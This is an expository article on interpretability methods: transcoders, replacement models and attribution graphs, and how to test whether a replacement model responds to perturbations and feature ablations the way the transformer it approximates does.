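# Testing whether replacement models respond to perturbations like the networks they approximate

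## Transcoders, replacement models and attribution graphs

A replacement model is an approximate copy of a neural network in which parts that are easier to interpret replace some of the original ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the steps a network takes from input to output, use these copies because the original is usually too hard to interpret directly. They can safely draw conclusions about the original from the copy only if both take roughly the same steps, and two networks can give identical answers by different steps. One way to check is to perturb both networks in the same way, for instance by increasing or decreasing an internal quantity, and compare the effects on later computation.

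The networks being approximated are transformers, the design behind today's large language models. The best-known version of the method comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes replacement models built for a small 18-layer research transformer and for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds further vectors to it, and the running total at a token's position is the residual stream. A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: each of its heads computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, and adds a weighted mix of their (linearly transformed) vectors to the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on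 each position alone. In its simplest form it multiplies the vector by one matrix, puts every entry of the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome back to the stream. With token positions left out, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

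After the last layer the model turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token that might come next.

This adding makes a transformer partly easy to analyze, because the input to a late layer is a sum of contributions from earlier parts, and one can measure the size of each. The MLPs are harder to analyze because their output is not a sum of separate effects of their inputs, and because a single MLP neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, which is known as polysemanticity.

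### Transcoder features

The standard remedy in 2024 was the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations at one point in a model as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, each of which tends to stand for something a person can name. Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out that a feature before an MLP connects to a feature after it through a great many neurons, and that the strength of this connection changes with the input, so measuring it on one sentence is a poor guide to its strength on the next.

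Their answer was the transcoder, which two earlier groups had proposed but not explored. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Like the MLP, it has one hidden layer, but a much wider one, and the training penalises activity in that layer so that few units are active at once. Each hidden unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector, whose dot product with the MLP's input determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder scales by that activation and adds to its output. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens that would activate it most included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to detect surnames, mostly Polish ones.

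Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on the 410-million-parameter model, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. To test how well a transcoder imitated its MLP, they replaced the MLP with the transcoder and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

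These were per-layer transcoders (PLTs): a feature writes only to the output of its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations there are

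$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}).$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}$ are the encoder vectors, and JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold as they are and sets the rest to zero. The CLT's estimate of $y^{\ell}$, the true MLP output at that layer, adds up what features at this layer and all earlier ones write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

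For a PLT, only the $\ell' = \ell$ term of the sum remains. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. This objective rewards correct outputs on activations that the original model produces, but it has no term for how those outputs should change when someone alters the activations.

CLTs are computationally demanding. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices in a CLT for a model with $L$ layers, compared with $L$ in a set of PLTs. The advantage of CLTs is simplicity, because a single CLT feature can replace a chain of similar PLT features in successive layers, though it may also skip steps that the original model performs.

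### The replacement model

The replacement model substitutes transcoder reconstructions for the MLP outputs at every layer and leaves attention running as usual. It is a complete working language model, but it performs worse than the original, partly because Ameisen and colleagues trained the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) only on activations from the original model. In the replacement model, an error at one layer makes the next layer's input slightly wrong, so the CLT receives activations unlike those in its training data, and the errors can compound.

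One simple check is how often the replacement model's most likely next token matches the original model's. With the 18-layer model's largest CLT, which has 10 million features, the tokens matched 50% of the time. The test used text from the Pile, a public dataset, and included only tokens that the original predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, in order to exclude uninteresting ones. This filter removes easy tokens, on which agreement would presumably be high, and tokens that the original gets wrong, on which it might be low. Agreement on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than 50%.

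### The local replacement model

A replacement model that picks a different token from the original half the time is an unreliable basis for explaining what the original did on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record its activations, and modify the replacement model to match them.

Building an attribution graph begins with freezing the attention patterns at their recorded values. The heads still carry information between positions, but the attention weights no longer depend on the heads' input vectors, so each head becomes a fixed linear map. The resulting model therefore cannot explain why the heads attend where they do.

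The equations above leave out normalisation. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each part reads it, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. This division is not linear because the denominator changes with the vector. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze these denominators.

What remains is the CLT's own inaccuracy. At every layer and position they add an error term, a constant vector equal to whatever the CLT misses on this prompt:

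$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}.$$

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly. Both models start from the same embeddings. Attention in the first layer applies the recorded attention patterns and normalization denominators to the same vectors, so its output is the same. The stand-in for the first MLP gives $\hat{y}^{1} + e^{1}$, which equals the original MLP's output, $y^{1}$. The second layer therefore receives the same input as in the original, and the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

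This argument holds however poorly the CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs. If all its decoder vectors were zero, its reconstructions would be zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the match would still be perfect. The match is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues write that it "does not guarantee" one.

A perturbation would show that the all-zero CLT is useless. If the input of an MLP shifts from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the original's output changes by $y(x+\delta) - y(x)$. Assuming for simplicity that $\hat{y}$ depends only on this one input, the output in the local replacement model changes by $\hat{y}(x+\delta) - \hat{y}(x)$. The error term is constant, so it cancels, and for the all-zero CLT the change is zero. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point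 and diverges from it elsewhere. The comparison is slightly too favorable, because even a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope at that point, while the local replacement model is only guaranteed to match its value.

### Attribution graphs

Freezing also makes the computation easy to divide up. With attention patterns and denominators fixed and the MLPs gone, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature. The quantity that a feature compares with its threshold, its preactivation, is a plain sum of contributions from elsewhere in the model. An attribution graph is a map of these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the output logits, and each edge has a weight

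$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight: the amount that one unit of activation in $s$ adds to the preactivation of the target $t$, along every linear route between them, whether straight up the residual stream or through frozen attention heads.

Dunefsky and colleagues had already worked out the simplest case, two PLT features at the same position with no attention head in between. The virtual weight is then the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. If the virtual weight is 0.5 and the source has an activation of 4, the edge weight is 2. For a CLT source feature, the virtual weight is the sum of these dot products over all its decoder vectors that write below the target's layer.

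On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. In the attribution graph, one main route runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and another runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features related to basketball. These routes come from a heavily simplified graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. They then group similar features by hand. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a route traced back to an error term stops there.

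Every edge in an attribution graph is calculated from the local replacement model and is correct for that model, but it is a hypothesis that the original network contains the same connection.

### Scores on undisturbed inputs

Researchers usually score transcoders with static measures, which compare the models on ordinary text without changing anything inside them. The most common is reconstruction error. The 10-million-feature CLT on the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 30-million-feature CLT had a higher error of 21.7%, with 235 features active. The top-token match of 50% is also a static score, but a stricter one, because an error anywhere in the model can cause a mismatch.

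Two further scores come from the graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error terms. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives each node partial credit for the share of its input that does not come from error terms. On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the PLT graph 0.37, while their completeness scores were almost equal at 0.80 and 0.78.

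Static scores do not always agree with one another. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built a replacement model for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, without using learned features. They kept only the most active MLP neurons and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This replacement model reconstructed MLP outputs considerably worse than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's. Adding terms that improved the reconstruction did not improve the predictions. A lower reconstruction error may therefore partly reflect detail that does not affect the model's subsequent behavior.

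Outside Anthropic, CLTs have stayed small. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, but according to the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it*, cross-layer ones exist only for the 270-million and 1-billion versions. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open training library, reports round figures for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B of 70 to 80% of variance explained, a replacement score of 0.8 and completeness of 0.95. The graph scores look better than those in the Anthropic example, but the models and prompts differ, and the only GPT-2 graph shown is for a rather easy prompt, 'The opposite of "large" is'. The paper does not report top-token match. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of rhyme planning, suppresses and injects features from two open CLTs for Gemma, labelled 426K and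 2.5M.

Barez and colleagues add that the fidelity results come mainly from small models and from short sequences of text similar to the training data, and they advise checking fidelity again on the model and task being studied. This is sensible, but repeating the same static measurements would not be enough. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT could reach zero error on its entire training distribution and still have learned a different function from the original model's, one that diverges from it on unfamiliar inputs.

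### Mechanistic faithfulness

Ideally, we would know a replacement model's mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which it computes its outputs by the same steps as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues introduce the term in a narrower sense, for how similarly the two models behave under perturbation, and elsewhere use it for the broader question of whether the original model really uses the mechanisms in the graph. We can measure faithfulness in the narrow sense, given a rule for how close two responses must be to count as alike. But this measurement is only evidence about faithfulness in the broad sense, because different steps could in principle produce similar responses to a perturbation.

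## What it means for two models to respond alike

Comparing the responses of two models takes four runs on the same prompt. Each model runs once undisturbed, which is its clean run, and once with a perturbation at a chosen layer and token position. Write $h^{\ell}$ for the original model's activations at some later layer $\ell$ in the clean run and $h^{\ell}_{\text{pert}}$ for its activations there in the perturbed run, with hats for the replacement model. The responses are

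$$\Delta^{\ell} = h^{\ell}_{\text{pert}} - h^{\ell}, \qquad \hat{\Delta}^{\ell} = \hat{h}^{\ell}_{\text{pert}} - \hat{h}^{\ell},$$

and response agreement is how closely $\hat{\Delta}^{\ell}$ matches $\Delta^{\ell}$. Ameisen and colleagues compute it at every layer downstream of the perturbation, so the result is a curve over depth.

The comparison uses the local replacement model because its unperturbed run matches the original model's, so any difference between the perturbed runs comes from the perturbation. With the full replacement model, the same perturbation would act on two different states.

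Subtracting the clean run removes the part of the perturbed activations that both models share because their clean runs coincide. Without the subtraction, almost any replacement model would look good. Suppose the clean vector has length 100 and each model's response has length 5, with the responses at right angles to each other and to the clean vector. The cosine similarity between the responses is 0, but between the perturbed activations it is 10,000/10,025, or about 0.998.

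### Direction and size

Ameisen and colleagues use two measures. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

$$c = \frac{\hat{\Delta} \cdot \Delta}{\|\hat{\Delta}\|\,\|\Delta\|}.$$

The cosine similarity between two models' responses to a perturbation is 1 when the responses point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Multiplying either response by a positive number does not change the cosine, so a replacement model that responds ten times too strongly can still have a cosine of 1.

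Normalised mean squared error is sensitive to direction and size together. It takes the squared distance between the responses and divides it by some reference amount. The natural reference is the squared length of the original's response:

$$E = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}.$$

With this normaliser, a short calculation links the two measures. Let $r = \|\hat{\Delta}\| / \|\Delta\|$ be the length of the replacement's response relative to the original's. Expanding the square gives $\|\hat{\Delta}\|^2 - 2\,\hat{\Delta}\cdot\Delta + \|\Delta\|^2$, and dividing each term by $\|\Delta\|^2$ gives

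$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc.$$

The main figures from Ameisen and colleagues for one layer after the intervention, a cosine of about 0.8 and an error of about 0.4, fit this formula with $r = 1$. This makes the normaliser plausible but doesn't prove it, because a different one could also give 0.4. The rest of this discussion assumes this normaliser.

| Relative length $r$ | Error at $c = 1$ | Error at $c = 0.8$ | Error at $c = 0.5$ |
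|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 |

A model that does not respond at all has an error of 1, so an error above 1 is worse than predicting that the perturbation has no effect. With a cosine of 0.8, the error exceeds 1 when the replacement's response is more than 1.6 times as long as the original's. At three times the length, the error is 5.2, even though the cosine is still 0.8.

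The table also shows that an error of 0.4 is ambiguous. At a cosine of 0.8 it could mean a response of the right length or one that is 40% too short. Rewriting the formula as

$$E = (1 - c^2) + (r - c)^2$$

separates the two sources of error. The first term comes from direction alone, and no rescaling of the response can remove it. The second is zero at $r = c$, so a replacement model with an imperfect direction gets its lowest error by responding somewhat too weakly. A low error is therefore no guarantee that the size is right, and it helps to report $r$ as well.

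The formula holds for a single pair of responses but can fail for averages. If ten perturbations all have a cosine of 0.8, and nine have $r = 1$ while one has $r = 3$, the average error is 0.88. Putting the average length ratio of 1.2 into the formula gives only 0.52. A few responses that are much too large can account for most of the average error while the average cosine is unaffected.

Ameisen and colleagues note that their normalised error depends on the scale of the perturbation. With this normaliser, if both models were linear, doubling the perturbation would double both responses and leave $E$ unchanged, so the dependence must come from nonlinear behaviour in at least one model. When they compare cross-layer with per-layer transcoders, they perturb features in layer 5 and scale each perturbation so that layer 6 changes by a constant proportion of its magnitude. Otherwise the comparison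 could favour one type of transcoder only because its features produced smaller disturbances.

Activations from the residual stream add a further complication. Both models carry the perturbation itself forward along the stream, whatever their MLPs do, and this shared part raises the agreement. Suppose a perturbation has length 1 and the original's next MLP reacts by adding a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to it. If the replacement model has an all-zero transcoder, whose output never changes, then its response is just the perturbation, leaving attention aside. It gets a cosine of 0.89 and an error of 0.2, which look respectable even though the transcoder computes nothing. Residual-stream scores should therefore be compared with those of an all-zero transcoder on the same perturbations, whose error may be well below 1. Comparing only the changes in MLP output would avoid the problem.

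### Three kinds of perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues perturb one token position at a time, in three ways. The simplest is to add a vector in a random direction to the residual stream. The second is to add a feature's encoder vector, the direction the feature detects. The third is to change the activation of an upstream feature and follow the effects into later layers.

These perturbations differ greatly in how strongly they affect the transcoder. A perturbation of a given length raises a feature's preactivation most when it points along the feature's encoder vector. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, a random perturbation of the same length typically moves that preactivation about 3% as far, because the typical cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is $1/\sqrt{1000}$. Random directions may also fall into dimensions that the model hardly uses.

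Encoder directions have the opposite problem. Ameisen and colleagues call them the most sensitive dimensions of the replacement model, but the original model may not be equally sensitive to them. The transcoder's training shapes each encoder vector to detect a pattern in the residual stream, and the original's MLPs write along it only incidentally. A poor score on this perturbation may therefore partly reflect that such a change would rarely occur in ordinary text.

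The original model has no features, so the experimenter changes an upstream feature there by editing the MLP output, replacing what the feature wrote at its old activation with what it would write at the new one. If the activation goes from 4 to 0, for example, the experimenter subtracts four times the feature's decoder vector from the MLP output. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the experimenter must also choose the last layer at which to apply the change, called the intervention layer. Ameisen and colleagues average over several choices of this layer.

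They believe this kind of perturbation is the most "on-distribution", meaning the closest to activity the model produces on real text, because decoder vectors learn to reproduce real MLP outputs. Adding or removing one changes the residual stream roughly as an MLP might have, along directions that later layers have learned to use.

This ranking of the three seems right, with some reservations. Features are usually active in groups, so changing one without the others can produce a combination that never occurs in text. The size of the change also matters, because a feature at ten times its usual activation is abnormal whatever its direction. Finally, the perturbation depends on the transcoder under test. Two transcoders of different sizes have different features, so a difference between their scores may partly reflect different perturbations. Random directions do not depend on the transcoder,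 which is a reason to keep them in the test despite their other weaknesses.

In all three cases, the perturbation can activate features in the replacement model that were inactive in the clean run and are therefore missing from the attribution graph. These features can make the replacement model respond differently from the original network.

### What stays fixed

The test holds attention patterns at their clean values in both models, but holds error terms and normalisation denominators at their clean values only in the replacement model. Each choice affects what the scores can show.

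In ordinary use, a perturbation can change where attention heads attend, and this may be its most important effect. Freezing the attention patterns in both models removes these effects from the comparison, so the test compares the replacement model with a modified version of the original.

In one of the failures they describe, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. They found three features that seem to mark the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Interventions showed that these features matter, but the choice depends on where the attention heads attend, and freezing the attention patterns fixes the answer. In a response test on this prompt, both models could keep answering B under perturbation and agree closely, even though neither includes the step that selects B.

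The error terms must keep their values from the unperturbed run. Recalculating them after the perturbation would make the replacement model's outputs match the original's perfectly, so the test could not measure whether the two models respond alike.

Constant error terms also explain how response agreement differs from reconstruction error. For one MLP and its transcoder, let $e(x) = y(x) - \hat{y}(x)$ be what the transcoder misses at input $x$. When the input moves to $x + \delta$, the two responses differ by $e(x+\delta) - e(x)$. Reconstruction error therefore measures how large $e$ is on clean inputs, while response agreement depends on how much $e$ changes. Suppose an MLP with a single input and output computes $2x + 10$. A transcoder that computes $2x$ misses 10 everywhere, but its response is exactly right. Another transcoder, which always outputs 12, has no reconstruction error at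 $x = 1$, but its output never changes with the input. Because the test does not penalize a constant omission, a transcoder could pass even if much of the MLP's output were left in error terms that nobody can interpret. Response agreement therefore cannot replace reconstruction error as a score.

The original model recalculates its normalisation denominators after a perturbation, but the replacement model keeps the old values. If a perturbation doubles the whole residual stream vector, the original model's denominator doubles too, so the next part of the model receives almost exactly the same input as before. In the replacement model, with the denominator fixed, the next part receives an input twice as large, and features there may activate far more strongly.

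This mismatch worsens the replacement model's score even if its transcoders are perfect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it explains why the responses differ so much in size while their directions remain correlated. An error far above 1 is therefore weak evidence against the features. Freezing the denominators in the original too, as the experimenters already do with attention, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the transcoders. But it would also move the original even further from the model people actually use.

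### Neighbouring tests

Response agreement compares whole vectors inside the model after a perturbation. It is easy to confuse with several other measurements, including top-token agreement, which uses only clean prompts. Top-token agreement is also coarse, since two models can agree on the most likely token and assign quite different probabilities to the rest.

Other experiments perturb a single model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* adds a vector of chosen length and direction to an activation, usually in layer 6, and measures how far the next-token probabilities and the layer-11 activations move. For small perturbations, the layer-11 activations move a distance proportional to the vector's length. These measurements show which directions GPT-2 is sensitive to, but not whether a replacement for part of GPT-2 has the same sensitivities.

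The most common experiment of this kind is ablation in the original model alone. A researcher removes a component and observes what happens to the output. When researchers remove everything outside a proposed circuit (a small subnetwork that is supposed to explain some behaviour), they call how much of the full model's performance the circuit keeps its faithfulness. This differs from the mechanistic faithfulness of a replacement model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that circuit faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices about how to ablate.

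The measured effect of ablating a component depends partly on what replaces its output. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ablated attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output, its output on another input or, as they propose, whichever constant does the least damage. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as the average. Their explanation is that ablation deletes the information the component carried, and the substitute value can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing.

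Spoofing makes it hard to judge a component's importance from ablation. It is less of a problem when comparing responses, because both models receive the same misleading value and we only test whether they react to it alike. Still, a strange enough value pushes both models far from normal activity, where their agreement or disagreement is weak evidence of how either handles ordinary text.

### Stimulus-response alignment

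Before circuit tracing, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) perturbed a model and its approximation together to test a much simpler kind of approximation, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The tuned lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, applies a learned linear map plus a constant vector, and converts the result into next-token probabilities. In effect, it replaces all the remaining layers with that one map. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate map for each layer to match the model's final predictions on ordinary text, so the lens could have learned to rely on patterns that correlate with those predictions but play no part in producing them.

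They checked for this in two steps. First, they required that directions in the stream that matter to the lens also matter to the model. They searched for the direction that changed the lens's output most when erased, then for the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Erasing a direction means setting the stream's component along it to its average value. They then erased each direction in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the rank correlation between effects on the lens and effects on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

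A direction could still matter to both in different ways, for example by making "dog" likelier in the lens and less likely in the model. The second requirement, stimulus-response alignment, rules this out. Belrose and colleagues call the change in the lens's output the stimulus and the change in the model's final output the response, though in the terms used here both are responses. They define the similarity with a geometry for probability distributions due to the statistician John Aitchison, which amounts to comparing changes in log-probability:

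$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i v_i^2}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the change in the lens's log-probability for token $i$, minus the weighted average of these changes over all tokens, and $v_i$ is the same quantity for the model. The weight $w_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ before the perturbation, which keeps thousands of very unlikely tokens from dominating the sum. The alignment is therefore a weighted correlation, across tokens, between the perturbation's effect on the lens and its effect on the model.

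To perturb a layer, they took its ten most influential directions and replaced the stream's components along them with those from a different, randomly chosen input, one token at a time. They used values the model had produced naturally so that its activity would stay fairly close to normal. Ameisen and colleagues later gave much the same reason for preferring upstream features. In Pythia 160M, the average alignment was higher at later layers, where the lens approximates fewer layers. At every layer, it was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for its predecessor, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to the intermediate stream.

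Li and Janson reused both requirements a year later, calling them magnitude correlation and direction similarity. They compared the tuned lens with their own OCA lens, which keeps the model's later MLPs and replaces the outputs of its later attention layers with learned constants at the last token position. The OCA lens scored significantly better on both measures at all layers, roughly as one would expect from an approximation that keeps more of the original model's components.

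Neither measure can detect an error in the overall size of effects. Alignment is a cosine, which Belrose and colleagues chose in order to control for magnitude. Magnitude correlation depends on the sizes of effects, but it is still perfect for a lens whose effects are all three times too large. The normalised error that Ameisen and colleagues use would be large for such a lens.

Both lens tests also cover only final predictions. According to Barez and colleagues, the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate computation even more than the logit lens does. It can still score well on alignment, because the output of a map that skips these steps can change in the same direction as the model's when someone perturbs the input. A replacement model has its own layers, so researchers can compare responses at intermediate layers as well as at the end.

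## Testing single connections by ablating features

Readers of an attribution graph usually care about a few of its connections rather than the whole replacement model. Each connection implies a prediction. For example, if the graph has a strong positive edge from a Michael Jordan feature to a basketball feature, then removing the Michael Jordan feature's output should lower the basketball feature's activation. Researchers test these predictions only in the original model, because the graph already gives the expected result. They measure a feature's activation there by applying the transcoder's encoder to the original model's residual stream.

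### Removing a cross-layer feature

Ablating a per-layer feature means editing only one MLP's output, but a CLT feature writes to several. Ameisen and colleagues warn that subtracting the feature's contribution to each output in turn, as the model runs, can count its effect twice.

Suppose the original model's first MLP writes 2 units along some direction in the residual stream, and the second MLP detects those 2 units and writes 3 more along the same direction. A CLT can represent both steps with one layer-1 feature that writes 2 units at layer 1 and 3 at layer 2. Ablating this feature should take the total from 5 to 0. But subtracting 2 at layer 1 already stops the second MLP from writing its 3, so subtracting another 3 at layer 2 brings the total to −3. The change is −8 instead of −5, and over many layers the excess can become much larger.

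The error does not always occur. If the second MLP were responding to something already in the stream before the first MLP, it would still write its 3, and the naive method would correctly give 0. The CLT feature has the same decoder vectors in both cases, so we can't tell from the feature which case applies.

Constrained patching gives 0 in both cases. The experimenter runs the original on the unaltered prompt, records its MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$, and chooses an intervention layer $k$. To change a feature's activation from $a$ to $a'$, the experimenter computes new outputs for every layer from the feature's own layer up to $k$,

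$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\, d^{\ell},$$

where $d^{\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. The model then runs again with those MLP outputs clamped, meaning held at the precomputed values whatever the MLPs receive as input. With $k = 2$ in the example, the two outputs are $2 - 2$ and $3 - 3$. MLPs above layer $k$ run freely.

The disadvantage is that a clamped MLP cannot respond to anything. The intervention also omits whatever the feature writes above layer $k$, so it may miss part of the feature's effect. Extending $k$ to the last layer would include everything the feature writes, but it would leave no MLP in the original model free to respond, so there would be nothing to test.

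Iterative patching lets effects spread within the range. After changing the feature, the experimenter recomputes the next layer's features from the altered stream, decodes them, and repeats this to the end of the range. The original model runs from there. But the replacement model determines how effects spread inside the range, and errors can build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider constrained patching better for checking graphs. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe an open library for building attribution graphs and perturbing features. It offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default, so anyone validating a graph with it should choose the method deliberately.

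### Direct and knock-on effects

For example, three features P, Q and R might read the residual stream at layers 1, 3 and 5. P excites Q, and Q excites R. On some prompt their activations are 4, 5 and 6. Q gets 2 of its 5 from P, and R gets 4 of its 6 from Q and nothing directly from P. The virtual weights are therefore 0.5 from P to Q and 0.8 from Q to R. According to the graph, setting P to zero should lower Q by 2, to 3, and R by $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, to 4.4.

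To test this in the original, the experimenter freezes the attention patterns and clamps the MLP outputs at layers 1 and 2. Q's input at layer 3 is then a sum of token embeddings, attention outputs and the two clamped MLP outputs. Only P's contribution has changed, and it reaches Q along the same linear routes that determine the edge weight. Q therefore falls to 3 regardless of how the original's MLPs work, an effect that Ameisen and colleagues say the experimenter gets "for free". Q could deviate from 3 only because the original recalculates its normalisation denominators.

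The effect on R is a real test because the MLPs at layers 3 and 4 run freely. R falls to 4.4 only if those MLPs react to the altered stream as the replacement model does. If R stays at 6, the original may not use the step through Q, or other components may have made up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

The result also depends on the range of layers:

| Test, with P set to 0 | Q | R |
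|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the graph | 3 | 4.4 |
| Constrained patching, layers 1–2 | 3, by construction | depends on the original model |
| Constrained patching, layers 1–4 | 3, by construction | 6, by construction |
| Iterative patching, layers 1–4 | 3, by construction | 4.4, by construction |

These values do not account for changes in normalisation or for features that the perturbation newly activates. With constrained patching up to layer 4, no MLP between Q and R can respond, so a correct graph would appear to fail. With iterative patching over the same layers, the transcoder itself computes the drop in R, so even a wrong graph would appear to succeed.

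Ameisen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a prompt that begins an acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Analytics" act mostly through features at layer 13 and above that promote the acronym's letters. As the intervention layer moves up, the effect of suppressing the Analytics features should therefore level off before layer 13. After that it should shrink, because the clamp covers more of the layers the effect has to pass through.

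### Indirect influence

A real graph has far too many paths to follow by hand, so Ameisen and colleagues add them up with matrix algebra. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same target:

$$\bar{A}_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |A_{s' \to t}|}.$$

Each entry is the share of target $t$'s input that comes directly from source $s$. The square of this matrix gives the shares that arrive by two-step paths, the cube those that arrive by three-step paths, and so on. The indirect influence matrix is the sum:

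$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I.$$

Despite its name, it includes direct edges as well. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model.

In the example, P supplies 2/5 of Q's input and Q supplies 4/6 of R's, so P's influence on R is $0.4 \times 0.667 \approx 0.27$. The drop in R predicted above, 1.6 out of 6, is also about 27%. When every contribution is positive and no feature crosses its threshold, influence is the fraction of the target's activation that removing the source would eliminate in the local replacement model.

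When some edges are negative, influence no longer matches the effect of ablation. Suppose a feature receives +5 from source U and −3 from source V, which gives it an activation of 2. The influences are 5/8 for U and 3/8 for V. Removing U switches the feature off, a change of 100%, while removing V raises its activation from 2 to 5, a change of 150%. V therefore has the larger effect despite its smaller influence. Influence and ablation effects could thus be imperfectly correlated even if the replacement model responded exactly like the original.

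### Influence compared with ablation

Ameisen and colleagues ran two validations, each on 20 prompts. In one, they ablated each feature in turn and measured the effect on the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They used constrained patching over several ranges of layers. They then measured how well three quantities predicted the size of the effect, using the correlation between logarithms. The feature's influence on the logits predicted it best, followed by its direct edges to the logits and then its activation alone.

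Influence includes paths with several steps, so its advantage over direct edges suggests that the indirect effects in the graphs are at least partly real. However, the influence scores are also normalised, which could account for some of the difference.

For the other validation, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graph and recorded the activations of the features downstream of it. They divided the change in each downstream feature by its original activation, took the absolute value, and compared the result with the ablated feature's influence on it. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values, averaged 0.72. In their scatter plots for three examples, few pairs of features had a large influence but no ablation effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

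This is decent evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which others, but weaker evidence about how they affect them. Both quantities are unsigned, so a connection that excites its target in the graph but inhibits it in the original network would count as a success if the sizes ranked correctly. A rank correlation, like the magnitude correlation in the tuned lens tests, would also miss an error that made every effect too large or too small by the same factor.

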